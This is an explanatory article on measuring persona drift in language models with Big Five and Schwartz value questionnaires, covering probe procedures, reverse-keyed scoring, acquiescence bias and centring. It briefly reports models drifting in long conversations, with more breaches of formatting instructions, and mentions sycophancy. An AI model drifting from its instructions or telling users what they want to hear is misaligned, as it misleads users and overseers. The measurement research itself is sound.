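# How answer format affects personality and value questionnaires used to track language models during conversations

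## What it means to ask a model a questionnaire item during a conversation

Personality and value questionnaires are lists of short statements that people rate to describe themselves. The respondent reads a statement such as "is talkative" and picks a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A researcher then combines the numbers into a score for each trait. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each one from the text before it. This text, called the context, includes the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The same model can therefore rate the same statement differently at the start of a conversation and two hundred messages later.

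Persona drift is a change, during a conversation, in the character or values a model expresses. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, describe a typical case: a model disclaims having preferences in a fresh chat, but names Python as its favourite programming language after a long coding session. They use "drift" only for a change in the observable manner of the replies, and assume no lasting self underneath. Drift can still matter in practice. In some Anthropic models, stronger drift was associated with longer outputs and more breaches of simple formatting instructions. It is less clear which kinds of conversation lead to drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, detected it most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations mostly stayed stable.

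A questionnaire given only at the start of a conversation cannot detect changes that happen later. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard tests present questions with almost no context, whereas users meet the model in contexts that no tester foresaw. Researchers therefore probe the model, which means asking it a question during the conversation to measure it, and asking again later. Often the question is an item, a single statement from a questionnaire. The answer depends partly on the model's state at that moment and partly on the wording of the statement, the order of the options and the kind of reply the researcher allows. Anyone comparing two scores has to work out which of these the difference reflects.

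### One probe, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model still describes itself as helpful after a long session. A well-known questionnaire has the item "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others".

The researcher first needs a conversation, which can be real or artificial. Ding and colleagues collected 57 long coding sessions from volunteers. Kovač and colleagues had two copies of one model talk to each other and instructed the second copy to play a human user who writes one sentence at a time. The researchers wrote the opening message to fix the topic ("Tell me a joke") and usually stopped the conversation after three messages.

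If the researcher typed a questionnaire item into the live conversation, the question and its answer would join the context and could influence everything afterwards, including later probes. Ding and colleagues therefore save the conversation at a chosen point, ask the question on a copy, and discard the copy, a procedure they call snapshot-then-probe. The original session continues without the question or answer in its context. Items could also influence one another, so Kovač and colleagues asked each of 40 items separately after the same conversation. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, instead gave all 57 items of a questionnaire in one message, because they wanted to see whether answers within a single session fit together. The model could then match later answers to earlier ones, so scores from the two procedures are not interchangeable.

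Then the researcher adds the item to the copy, with the answer options and an instruction to reply with one of them. The item would be an abrupt change of subject in a coding session, so Ding and colleagues begin their probes with "Set the coding task aside for a moment." The instruction about the reply matters because chat models tend to write paragraphs. Many also decline questions about personal opinions and experiences, according to a review by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*. To get around refusals, researchers demand only a number, reword the item in the third person or give the model a role to play. Each of these changes the question slightly, so a researcher who uses one at the first probe has to use it again at the second.

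A reply of "4" is easy to read. If the reply is "I would say 4, since I try to be useful", a program has to find the number, by matching patterns or with a purpose-built parser. Wen and colleagues list a third method, which uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answer tokens. The methods can give different results. A model that gives "4" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40% will usually produce a 4, but may well produce a 5 when the same probe is repeated.

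After scoring both sets of answers, as explained below, the researcher subtracts the earlier score from the later one. To interpret the difference, the researcher needs to know how much scores change by themselves. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) tested this by giving simulated characters a 44-item personality questionnaire twice with no event in between. Their scores moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points, depending on the model, compared with 0.100 to 0.237 points when the characters went through a life event and reflected on it. For those models, a shift of 0.05 after a long conversation would be unremarkable. Ding and colleagues also use a control context of meaningless filler with the same length and pattern of turns as the real session. If the model answers differently after the real session than after the filler, length alone cannot explain the difference.

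### The Big Five questionnaires

The item about helpfulness comes from the Big Five Inventory, or BFI. The Big Five are broad dimensions on which people differ: openness (curiosity, imagination, interest in art), conscientiousness (order, dutifulness, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness, energy), agreeableness (trust, altruism, modesty) and neuroticism (anxiety, irritability, low mood). All the usual questionnaires for them use Likert items, which have an ordered answer scale.

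The full BFI has 44 items, eight to ten for each trait. For surveys without room for that many, Rammstedt, Kemper and colleagues offer the BFI-10 in *A Short Scale for Assessing the Big Five Dimensions of Personality*. It has two items per trait and takes people about a minute. The much longer IPIP-NEO-300 divides each trait into six narrower facets and measures each facet with ten items. Respondents mark short items such as "Love to help others" on a five-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". The items come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a collection of more than 3,000 items that anyone may copy, edit or translate for free.

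Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, describes how the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built the long version. Goldberg correlated people's answers to 1,252 candidate items with their scores on an established commercial test, the NEO PI-R, and kept the items that correlated most strongly with each facet. He then removed near-duplicates and items that did not fit the facet's theme. Johnson later cut the list to 120 items, four per facet.

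### Schwartz's values and the portrait questionnaires

Traits describe how a person tends to behave, while values describe what they consider important. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: benevolence, universalism, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement are compatible because one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, as power does with universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). A refined version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

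Direct questions about values are rather abstract, so each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. One benevolence portrait begins, "It's very important to him to help the people around him." Respondents answer on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the PVQ uses portraits because people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in somebody else.

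The PVQ exists in forms of 21, 40 and 57 items. The European Social Survey uses the 21-item form, and the 57-item form, the PVQ-RR, measures each of the 19 refined values with three portraits. The shorter forms are less precise. Schwartz reports alpha, an index from 0 to 1 of how consistent the answers to items on the same value are. For the ten values, alpha averages 0.57 in the 21-item form, 0.64 in the 40-item form and 0.77 in the 57-item form.

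| Questionnaire | Items | Scores | Answer scale | Reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 44 | 5 traits | 1–5, agreement | 16 |
| BFI-10 | 10 | 5 traits | 1–5, agreement | 5 |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | 300 | 5 traits, 30 facets | 1–5, accuracy | about half |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | 10 values | 6 steps, likeness | none |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 10 values | 6 steps, likeness | none |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 10 or 19 values | 6 steps, likeness | none |

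### Scoring a set of items by hand

The last column of the table shows the direction of each item's wording. Agreement raises the trait score on a forward-keyed item and lowers it on a reverse-keyed one, such as "tends to find fault with others" for agreeableness. The key in Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* marks reverse-keyed items with an R. Before adding up the ratings, the scorer flips those for reverse-keyed items. On a five-point scale, this means subtracting the rating from 6, so a 1 becomes a 5, a 2 becomes a 4 and a 3 stays the same. Macmillan's textbook version of the BFI-10 prints an incorrect rule that turns a 2 into a 5 and a 4 into a 1, which would score moderate answers as extreme ones.

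Johnson's four items for altruism, a facet of agreeableness, are a convenient example because two are scored forward and two in reverse. The ratings below are invented to represent one model's answers at messages 10 and 200 of a conversation.

| Item | Key | Rating, message 10 | Points | Rating, message 200 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love to help others | + | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Am concerned about others | + | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
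| Am indifferent to the feelings of others | − | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Take no time for others | − | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 18 | | 15 |

IPIP's official rule is to sum the points, which gives 18 out of 20 at first and 15 later. Many studies average the points instead and would report a fall from 4.5 to 3.75. In this example, the forward ratings fell or stayed the same while the reverse ratings rose, as one would expect if the self-description really had become less altruistic. If all four ratings had risen by the same amount, the total would not have changed. Many test authors therefore mix the two directions to protect against response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

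The PVQ offers no such protection, because every portrait describes someone who holds the value in question. Its scoring is simpler; in the 21-item form, for example, the benevolence score is the average of two ratings. The card that interviewers use in the European Social Survey assigns 1 to "very much like me" and 6 to the opposite end, so the German social science institute GESIS advises researchers to subtract every rating from 7 before scoring. Most studies of language models number the scale the other way, with 6 as the closest match. GESIS also recommends centring, which means subtracting the respondent's average over all 21 items from each value score.

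### One question in four forms

A rating is one way to ask about helpfulness. The researcher could also make the model choose between two statements, let it describe itself freely, or give it a task.

In the rating form, the model receives the BFI item and returns a number, say 5, on a scale the researcher designed. The record contains no reasons or examples, and it doesn't show what the model would give up to be helpful.

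For a forced choice, the researcher could ask which of two IPIP statements describes the model better, "Love to help others" or "Carry out my plans". The reply shows which statement the model ranks higher, but not how well either one describes it. A respondent who is very helpful and even more methodical would pick the second statement, and so would one who is low on both traits but slightly more methodical than helpful.

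A free-text probe might read "How do you usually respond when somebody needs help?" The model answers in its own words, and the answer then has to be turned into a measurement. Ding and colleagues have a second model grade such answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the manner of an assistant), without telling it which context each answer came from. *SPASM* (2026) uses probes such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" before and during a conversation. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The drift at a given turn is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the new answer and the one from before the conversation. This distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It measures how much the answer changed, but somebody has to read the answers to learn what changed.

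All three forms are self-report, because the model describes itself. In the fourth, it has to act. For example, a user pastes in forty badly formatted references, mentions a deadline and asks for all of them in one citation style. The researcher counts how many references the model corrects, or notes that it fixed five and explained how to do the rest. Researchers can sometimes score such behavior without a judge. In one of Ding and colleagues' tests, the model must reply with a single computer command and "no preamble, no markdown", and a short program checks whether it complied. But one task captures only one narrow kind of help, and the result depends on the model's skill as well as its willingness.

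The vignette falls between the third and fourth forms. The model reads about a situation and writes a short essay on it, which human raters assess. Wen and colleagues count this as an analysis of the model's text. The situation is concrete, but the model still only describes what it would do.

A model's ratings of itself may not agree with observers' ratings. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models playing characters with pronounced traits rated themselves almost the same at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, while observers' ratings of the same characters fell.

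### Why researchers use questionnaires, and what they assume

Questionnaires are appealing partly because they are quick to give. Ten items need ten very short replies, so a researcher can repeat them at many points in a long session, whereas forty references take time to correct and check. The wording and scale also stay fixed, so researchers can compare one model with another, or a model with people. Rozen and colleagues, for example, could compare their models' value rankings with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

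The third attraction is that psychologists have already tested the questionnaires on people. One way to check a questionnaire's validity, meaning whether it measures what it is meant to measure, is to compare people's self-ratings with ratings by others who know them. Johnson had data on 420 Americans who filled in the IPIP-NEO-300 and whose acquaintances described them on the BFI. Across the five traits, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.48 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Agreeableness, the trait that covers helpfulness, had the lowest correlation, at 0.38. In a separate sample of 160 people, self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings of altruism correlated at 0.16. This suggests that helpfulness is among the harder traits to learn from self-ratings, even in people.

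If a person gives similar answers to similar items, repeats them months later, and friends broadly agree with them, psychologists infer that the answers reflect a lasting trait rather than a passing state. Studies that apply this method to models also assume that a model has acquired a personality in training and that tests designed for people can measure it. Wen and colleagues call these assumptions existence and measurability. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Large language model psychometrics*. They treat a model's "personality" as a systematic pattern in its responses, without claiming that it has an inner life, and warn that models' sensitivity to wording and context makes it harder to assume that their traits are stable.

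Value questionnaires assume that a respondent's values are stable and coherent, but two studies cast doubt on this assumption for language models. Kovač and colleagues found that conversations about unrelated topics, such as chess or grammar, changed many models' answers about values, which we wouldn't expect in a person. Rozen and colleagues found that models given the questionnaire with no further instructions either gave nearly the same answers on every run or gave conflicting answers to items about the same value. They concluded that such models cannot count as individuals with coherent priorities. Both studies used models that are now old, so the size of the problem may have changed, but the assumption still needs to be checked for each new model.

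The PVQ adds another difficulty, because the respondent has to decide what "like me" means. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, collected models' explanations along with their ratings. On a portrait of someone who wants to impress others, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Google's Gemini 2.0 also said it had no wish to impress, but reasoned that users and developers do judge its performance, and chose "a little like me". The two explanations are similar and differ mostly in how each model applied the question to itself. Within one conversation, a model that played a character at message 10 and answered as an AI at message 200 might likewise lower its ratings for power and achievement without treating the user any differently.

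## How a change in answering style can look like a change in personality or values

A language model can also change its ratings without interpreting the questions differently. During a long conversation, it may start to rate every statement higher, whatever the statement says. Its rating for "I worry about things" would then go up, but so would its rating for "I keep my cool", which means the opposite. A researcher who asked only about worrying would conclude that the model had become more anxious.

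Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a short equation to separate this kind of response bias from the trait. When they applied it to 56 models, bias explained far more of the variation between models than traits did. A researcher can apply the same equation to a single model by treating it as a new respondent at each point in the conversation. Their data do not show whether bias shifts during a conversation, because they tested the models outside any conversation with a user.

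### One equation for every answer

The equation breaks each answer into four parts:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's true position on the same scale as the answers. Bias is the number of points the respondent adds to every answer regardless of content. A positive bias is a tendency to agree, which psychologists call acquiescence, and a negative bias is a tendency to disagree. Noise is whatever remains, and it differs from item to item.

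Take a respondent with an altruism of 4 and a bias of 0.5, and leave out the noise. For "Love to help others", the equation gives 3 + (4 − 3) + 0.5 = 4.5. For the reverse-keyed "Take no time for others", it gives 3 − (4 − 3) + 0.5 = 2.5. Without the bias, the answers would be 4 and 2. The trait moves the two answers apart, while the bias lifts both. (Real ratings are whole numbers, so a value such as 4.5 only appears as an average.)

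Over enough items the noise averages out, which leaves two simple expressions for the mean ratings. Both use the ratings as the respondent gave them, before anybody flips the reverse-keyed ones:

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding the two lines removes the trait. Solving for what is left gives the two estimates that Meyer and colleagues use:

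trait = midpoint + ½ × (forward mean − reverse mean)

bias = ½ × (forward mean + reverse mean) − midpoint

Half the difference between the means measures how far the trait lies from the midpoint, and half their sum measures how far the respondent leans towards one end of the scale.

### A false drift in numbers

Suppose a researcher measures a model's neuroticism on a five-point scale. Early in a conversation, the model's mean rating is 2.0 on the forward-keyed items and 4.0 on the reverse-keyed items. Later, the means are 2.6 and 4.6.

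| | Early | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mean | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Reverse mean, before flipping | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| Trait estimate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Bias estimate | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Score from forward items only | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Score from reverse items only, after flipping | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Score with a quarter of the items reversed | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| Score with half of the items reversed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

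The trait estimate is 3 + ½ × (2.0 − 4.0) = 2.0 at the first point and 3 + ½ × (2.6 − 4.6) = 2.0 at the second, so only the bias has changed. But the model would appear 0.6 points more neurotic if the questionnaire had only forward-keyed items, and 0.6 points calmer if it had only reverse-keyed items. Even the 0.3-point shift from the set with a quarter of its items reversed is larger than the largest average shift that *Do AI Personas Grow?* found after simulated characters went through a life event.

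The four invented altruism ratings used earlier to show the scoring rules give a different result. The forward mean fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and the reverse mean rose from 1.5 to 2.5, so the trait estimate fell from 4.5 to 3.75 and the bias rose from 0 to 0.25. Most of the change is in the trait, with a small change in answering style.

A researcher can often tell whether the trait or the bias has changed more without estimating either change. The forward mean changes by the bias change plus the trait change, and the reverse mean changes by the bias change minus the trait change. The product of these two shifts is the square of the bias change minus the square of the trait change. The bias has therefore changed more if both means move in the same direction, which makes the product positive, and the trait has changed more if they move in opposite directions.

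Meyer and colleagues use the same logic across many respondents. If trait and bias vary independently, the covariance of the forward and reverse means equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. From the correlation r between the two means, they then calculate the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

share due to bias = (1 + r) / 2

A correlation of −0.8 means that bias accounts for 10% of the differences, and a correlation of +0.8 means 90%. With few items, noise moves the correlation towards zero and the estimated share due to bias towards 50%. A researcher with many conversations could apply the formula to changes instead of levels by correlating the change in the forward mean with the change in the reverse mean across conversations.

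### How much bias gets into a score

The figures of 0.6 and 0.3 in the example follow from a general rule. Flipping subtracts the reverse mean, 2 × midpoint − trait + bias, from twice the midpoint, which leaves trait − bias. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the whole score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − p) × (trait + bias) + p × (trait − bias) = trait + bias × (1 − 2p)

When no items are reverse-keyed (p = 0), all of the bias enters the score. Reversing a quarter of the items halves the bias, and reversing half removes it. If more than half are reversed, the bias has the opposite sign.

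Established questionnaires differ a good deal in this respect, and so do the traits within one questionnaire. The table shows how each score would change if the bias rose by 0.6 and everything else stayed the same.

| Scale | Reverse-keyed items | False change in score |
|---|---|---|
| BFI-44, openness | 2 of 10 | +0.36 |
| BFI-44, extraversion or neuroticism | 3 of 8 | +0.15 |
| BFI-44, agreeableness or conscientiousness | 4 of 9 | +0.07 |
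| BFI-10, any trait | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| IPIP-NEO-300, neuroticism | 27 of 60 | +0.06 |
| PVQ, any value | none | +0.60 |

On the BFI-44, a uniform shift in answering style would raise openness about five times as much as agreeableness. The model would seem to become more curious and imaginative as the conversation went on, which is a specific and believable change of character. The questionnaire therefore needs to be balanced within each trait and facet that the researcher wants to report, not just roughly balanced as a whole.

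For two points in a conversation, the rule becomes:

change in score = change in trait + change in bias × (1 − 2p)

A constant bias cancels when one score is subtracted from another, even if every item is forward-keyed. A model that always adds 0.6 to its answers scores 0.6 too high at both message 10 and message 200, so the difference between the two scores is correct. Comparisons over time are safer in this respect than comparisons between models, which may have quite different biases. But the bias cancels only if it stays the same, and a long conversation changes the text from which the model computes its answers. If that can change the trait, it may also change the bias.

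The share of reverse-keyed items must also stay the same from one probe to the next. A researcher might use new items at the second probe so that the model cannot copy its earlier ratings. If the first set is all forward-keyed and the second is balanced, a constant upward bias of 0.6 produces an apparent fall of 0.6 in the trait. The researcher can avoid both problems by asking the same items each time on a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy.

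A change in bias may be interesting in itself, because a model that increasingly agrees with any statement has changed in a way users might notice. However, Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards agreement and others away from it, and they doubt that sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear) explains the pattern. A model that tends to choose high numbers on a questionnaire does not necessarily give in more easily in an argument.

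### The Schwartz portraits all point the same way

None of this helps with the PVQ, which has no reverse-keyed items. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, prints the 21 portraits he proposed for the European Social Survey and a longer list of 40. In both lists, every portrait describes somebody who wants what the value stands for. The two power portraits in the shorter list, for example, describe a man who wants to be rich and one who wants to be in charge. Neither list includes a portrait of a man who doesn't care about money, for which agreement would lower the power score. Schwartz explains that phrases such as "wants", "looks for" and "tries hard" show that the person is motivated to reach one of the ten goals.

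Some portraits contain a negative, such as the tradition item about a man who "thinks it's important not to ask for more than what you have". Agreeing with it still indicates a stronger endorsement of the value, so the item is forward-keyed. The 57-item form follows the same pattern with shorter texts. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), who tested it in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, describe each item as one sentence about the goals, aspirations or wishes that a person considers important.

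In the equation, a PVQ score is trait plus bias, and there is no second equation to separate the two. If a model's benevolence rating rises by 0.6, the cause could be a change in values, a change in answering style or any mixture of them.

The answer scale makes bias even harder to recognise because it has four options for degrees of similarity and only two for dissimilarity. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that people tend to regard holding values as socially desirable, so the scale needs finer distinctions on the positive side. The numerical midpoint of 3.5 therefore falls between "a little like me" and "moderately like me" rather than at a neutral position. Ordinary respondents can be expected to give high average ratings, so a high average doesn't by itself indicate acquiescence.

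Schwartz instead dealt with excessive agreement by making some portraits more extreme. When nearly everyone said a portrait resembled them, he added "very", as in "Being very successful is important to him". Four of the 21 proposed portraits contain the word for this reason. This spreads the answers out, but agreeing with a portrait still always counts toward the value it describes.

### What centring repairs

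Schwartz considers it critical to correct PVQ scores for the way people use the scale. Some respondents rate most values as highly important, some stay near the middle, and others give high ratings to only a few. He also argues that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so the relative importance of a person's values matters more than the level of any one of them. Going to church, for instance, may express tradition at the expense of hedonism or stimulation.

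He offers two corrections. He prefers to treat each respondent's mean rating over all items as a covariate, a variable that the statistical analysis holds constant. This requires a sample of respondents, which a researcher with one model and two probes doesn't have. The alternative is to centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's mean rating from them. Rozen and colleagues did this separately for every conversation in which a model completed the questionnaire.

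Centring works because a uniform bias raises the mean by as much as it raises each value score. If the bias goes up by 0.6 during a conversation, all ten value scores and their mean rise by 0.6, so the centred scores don't change. This removes the false drift even though the questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items.

But the mean reflects the values as well as the bias, so a real change in one value also changes the centred scores of all the others. If benevolence truly rises by 1.0 and the other nine values stay the same, the mean of the ten equally weighted values rises by 0.1. After centring, benevolence appears to rise by 0.9, and each of the other nine appears to fall by 0.1.

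| What really changed | Raw scores | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bias rises by 0.6 | all ten +0.6 | no change |
| All ten values rise by 0.6 | all ten +0.6 | no change |
| Benevolence rises by 1.0 | benevolence +1.0, others 0 | benevolence +0.9, others −0.1 |
| Benevolence rises by 1.0 and bias by 0.6 | benevolence +1.6, others +0.6 | benevolence +0.9, others −0.1 |
| Universalism rises by 1.0, power falls by 1.0 | +1.0 and −1.0, others 0 | +1.0 and −1.0, others 0 |

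In the shortest form of the questionnaire, universalism has three of the 21 items and the other values have two each. A real rise of 1.0 in universalism would therefore appear as a rise of 0.86, and every other value would appear to fall by 0.14. In the 57-item form, a real rise of 1.0 in one of the 19 narrower values would appear as a rise of 0.95, and the others would appear to fall by 0.05.

An error of 0.1 is small, but it grows when several values move together. If a supportive conversation raises benevolence, universalism and conformity by 1.0 each, the mean rises by 0.3, so the other seven values appear to fall by 0.3. Someone who looked only at the centred scores might report that power and achievement had become less important to the model, even though its ratings for both were unchanged. Values can also appear to rise. If a model switches from playing a character to answering as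 an AI without personal ambitions, and its ratings for power and achievement each drop by 2 points, the mean drops by 0.4 and benevolence appears to rise by 0.4, even if its rating stays the same.

When values are weighted equally, their centred scores always add up to zero, so one score cannot rise unless another falls. Like scores from many forced-choice questionnaires, these scores are ipsative, meaning they show only how a value stands relative to the respondent's other values.

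### Is the average rating only a matter of style?

As the first two rows of the table show, centring removes a change in bias, but it also removes a real change that affects all ten values equally. Whether this matters depends on what the average rating means, and psychologists disagree about that.

Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating across all values can have real meaning and should not always be treated as an artefact. Someone who gives low ratings to all values may not care much about guiding principles, while someone who gives many high ratings may be more "value-guided" in general. Borg and Bardi reached this conclusion after comparing the average ratings of people in 29 European countries with answers about such things as optimism, energy and a sense of direction in life. They also cite a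 longitudinal study of response styles that advised against correcting scores for those styles.

Some evidence also supports correcting for answering style. Borg and Bardi mention an earlier study of people with little formal education, whose raw Big Five ratings did not form the expected five groups. After the researchers subtracted each person's mean rating, the five traits emerged clearly. A person's average seems to have reflected mostly answering style in that study, but partly what the questionnaire was meant to measure in the European data.

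Centring can also change how strongly a value appears related to something else. In a review of 60 studies that Borg and Bardi discuss, the correlation between power and agreeableness was −0.57 with centred value scores and −0.25 with raw ones. Centred scores measure how highly people rate power compared with their other values, while raw scores measure only how highly they rate power.

A language model may at first say that it has no personal goals and rate every portrait 2, then later rate every portrait 4 while playing a character. Its centred scores would stay the same despite this considerable change in how it presents itself. So it makes sense to report the change in the average rating alongside the centred scores. If only the average has changed, the PVQ alone is not enough to tell whether the model's values or its answering style changed.

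A partial check is to estimate the bias from a balanced set of Big Five items, asked on the same copies of the conversation. If the bias rose by a similar amount, a change in answering style becomes the more likely explanation. This is only a hint, because the two questionnaires use different scales, and Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was more consistent within one questionnaire than between different types of measure.

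### Why two or three portraits are not enough

Researchers who probe a model frequently may want to use only a few items each time. This is a problem for the PVQ, because the mean must cover the whole range of values to serve as a baseline. If the probe consists of two benevolence portraits, the mean is the benevolence score itself, and subtracting it always leaves zero.

Adding portraits for other values helps only a little. With n equally weighted values, a real rise of 1.0 in one appears as a rise of 1 − 1/n, and each of the others appears to fall by 1/n. If a probe has one portrait each for benevolence and power, a real rise of 1.0 in benevolence appears as +0.5 for benevolence and −0.5 for power, the same scores that a real half-point rise in benevolence and half-point fall in power would produce. Adding a portrait for security changes the scores to +0.67 for benevolence and −0.33 for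 each of the other two. The result therefore depends heavily on which values the researcher includes.

Very short value questionnaires for people avoid this by covering all the values. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describes forms with ten and twenty items and recommends centring scores on the mean of all the items in the form. Centring probably requires at least ten portraits.

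Missing answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a model gives nine values a 4.5 and power a 2. The mean is 4.25, so the nine values have centred scores of +0.25. If the model refuses to answer the power portraits at the next probe, the mean of the remaining answers is 4.5 and the nine centred scores drop to zero, even though the model rated those values the same both times. The researcher should calculate both means from the items that the model answered on both occasions.

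Short Big Five probes are easier to protect, since one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item per trait are enough to cancel the bias, but they are still imprecise. If the noise in each answer is new each time and has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two such two-item scores also has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 60 items, half of them reversed, that standard deviation would be about 0.09. A drift of 0.3 would be clear with 60 items, but with two items the researcher would have to repeat the probe over many conversations to detect it.

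As another remedy, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items without changing the items themselves, though they have not tested this. In principle, it could also work for short PVQ probes. It might cancel a preference for high numbers or for one end of the list, but a model that favors the words "like me" would still choose them wherever they appeared.

### What the equation leaves out

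The equation allows for only one kind of bias, a constant number of points added to every answer. Other influences on the ratings are counted as part of the trait or distort the estimates of both the trait and the bias.

Social desirability is the most important of these. A respondent who wants to look good agrees with "Love to help others" and disagrees with "Take no time for others". The two answers move apart, just as they would if the respondent had become more altruistic, so Meyer and colleagues count social desirability as part of the trait. If a model describes itself more favorably late in a conversation than at the start, even a perfectly balanced questionnaire will show higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism, with no change in bias.

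The equation also has no term for a preference for extreme or middle options. A model might rate forward-keyed agreeableness items at 4 and reverse-keyed ones at 2, then later use 5 and 1 because it has begun to avoid moderate answers. Its trait estimate rises from 4 to 5, while its bias estimate remains at 0. The same habit lowers a neuroticism score of 2 to 1. If a model begins to prefer the middle of the scale, all its trait scores move towards 3. When all the trait scores move away from the midpoint at once, or all move towards it, the researcher should count how often the model chose each option before concluding that its personality has changed.

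Centring doesn't solve this either. Suppose a model rates benevolence 5 and power 3, and its mean rating over all values is 4. If it later rates them 6 and 2 and the mean stays at 4, their centred scores change from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2. Dividing each score by the spread of the respondent's ratings would reduce the effect, but Schwartz prefers not to do that because it magnifies errors in single answers and because he regards differences in spread as real differences in how sharply people distinguish between their values.

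Finally, the equation has no upper or lower limit, but the scale does. A model with an agreeableness of 4.8 and no bias has a forward mean of 4.8 and a reverse mean of 1.2. If its bias rises by 0.6, the reverse mean rises to 1.8, but the forward mean can only rise to 5. The trait estimate then falls from 4.8 to 4.6, and the bias estimate rises by only 0.4. So even on a balanced questionnaire, a change in answering style can look like a small drop in agreeableness if the model already rates itself near the top of the scale.

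## Experiments with statements worded in opposite directions

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reported an early sign that real models have enough bias to make separating it from traits worthwhile. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered 50 Big Five items from the IPIP and often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. To measure this, the researchers flipped the ratings of the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from the average of the forward-keyed ones. A consistent respondent scores 0, and one who answers 5 to everything scores 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models 1.5, while about a million people who had taken the same test online averaged close to 0. This index is twice the bias in the equation, so the models added roughly 0.3 to 0.75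 points to every answer.

Evidence from three models, all long since replaced, is limited. The largest study so far, by Meyer and colleagues, covers 56 models.

### The same 300 items for people and models

Of the 56 models, 46 have freely available weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The other ten are commercial, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered the IPIP-NEO-300, one item per chat, and was told to act as a respondent and return only one of the permitted answers. Meyer and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people from an archive that Johnson had collected.

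For each trait, they correlated respondents' mean scores on the forward statements with their mean scores on the reverse statements, without flipping the reverse scores. The trait shifts the two means in opposite directions, while the bias shifts them in the same direction. The correlation is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

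| Trait | 20,993 people | All 56 models | 51 models whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

For all five traits, the correlation is negative in people and positive across models. The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number to every item, which is the most extreme bias possible because content has no influence on the answers. Without them, the correlations are somewhat weaker, but none changes sign.

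The share of differences due to bias is (1 + r) / 2, which for neuroticism is (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.84 across models and (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 0.09 across people. Over the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of those between people. Without the five models that gave constant answers, the range for models is about 78–87%. These figures are rough because there were so few respondents. The 95% confidence interval for the agreeableness correlation is 0.42 to 0.75, which gives a share of 71% to 88%.

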